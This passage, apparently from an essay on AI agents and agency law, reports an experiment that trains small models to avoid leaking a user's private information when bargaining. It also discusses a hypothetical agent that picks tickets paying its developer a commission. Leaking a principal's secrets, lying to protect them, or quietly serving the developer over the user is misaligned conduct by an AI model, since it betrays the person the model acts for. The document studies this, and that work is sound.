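| Marin-8B | 56.6 → 13.0 | 51.5 → 62.5 | 51.6 → 80.5 |

These are small models. Without this training, the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had leakage scores of 11.3% and 19.3%. Instructing the small models to protect their principal cut Llama's leakage to 19.3%, left Marin's almost unchanged, and improved Qwen's decisions more than this training did. Training a small model on mathematics improved its mathematics but didn't reliably make it more loyal.

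Huang and colleagues tested two of the trained models against an opponent that wasn't used in training, and most of the improvement in leakage remained. The models don't seem to have learned to protect secrets by lying. In samples of 500 replies, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, with similar rates before and after training. A weakness is that language models did most of the judging. When people rated 60 of the bargaining replies, their leakage scores correlated at 0.775 with the judge's, which is good but leaves room for error.

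The trained models still tended to fail by saying too much, for example by supporting a reasonable request with a private fact nobody had asked for. In a human agent, we would usually call this indiscreet rather than disloyal. The Restatement forbids an agent to pass on confidential information *for her own purposes or a third party's*, and a clerk who carelessly mentions Ana's deadline has no such purpose. Much of what the experiment measures is therefore closer to an agent's duty of care than to her duty of loyalty, though the distinction matters less to Ana, who pays more in either case.

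The training shows that developers can change how well a program protects its principal without appealing to any interest the program has. If a desire is a disposition to act on one's beliefs, they may have given the program a desire to protect her. If loyalty is conduct, it doesn't matter whether the program has that desire. But the opponents in these experiments were always outsiders, such as a seller who wants to know a buyer's budget. A program could protect Ana perfectly from the airline and still choose the ticket that pays its developer a commission, and the developer could train it to do so in the same way.

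A principal can consent to a human agent's conflict of interest, but only for a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction, and only after the agent has disclosed the material facts. If the company that provides the program is Ana's agent, as Cheong and colleagues suggest it may be, it would have to tell her about the commission. They warn that, in practice, providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can claim from them.
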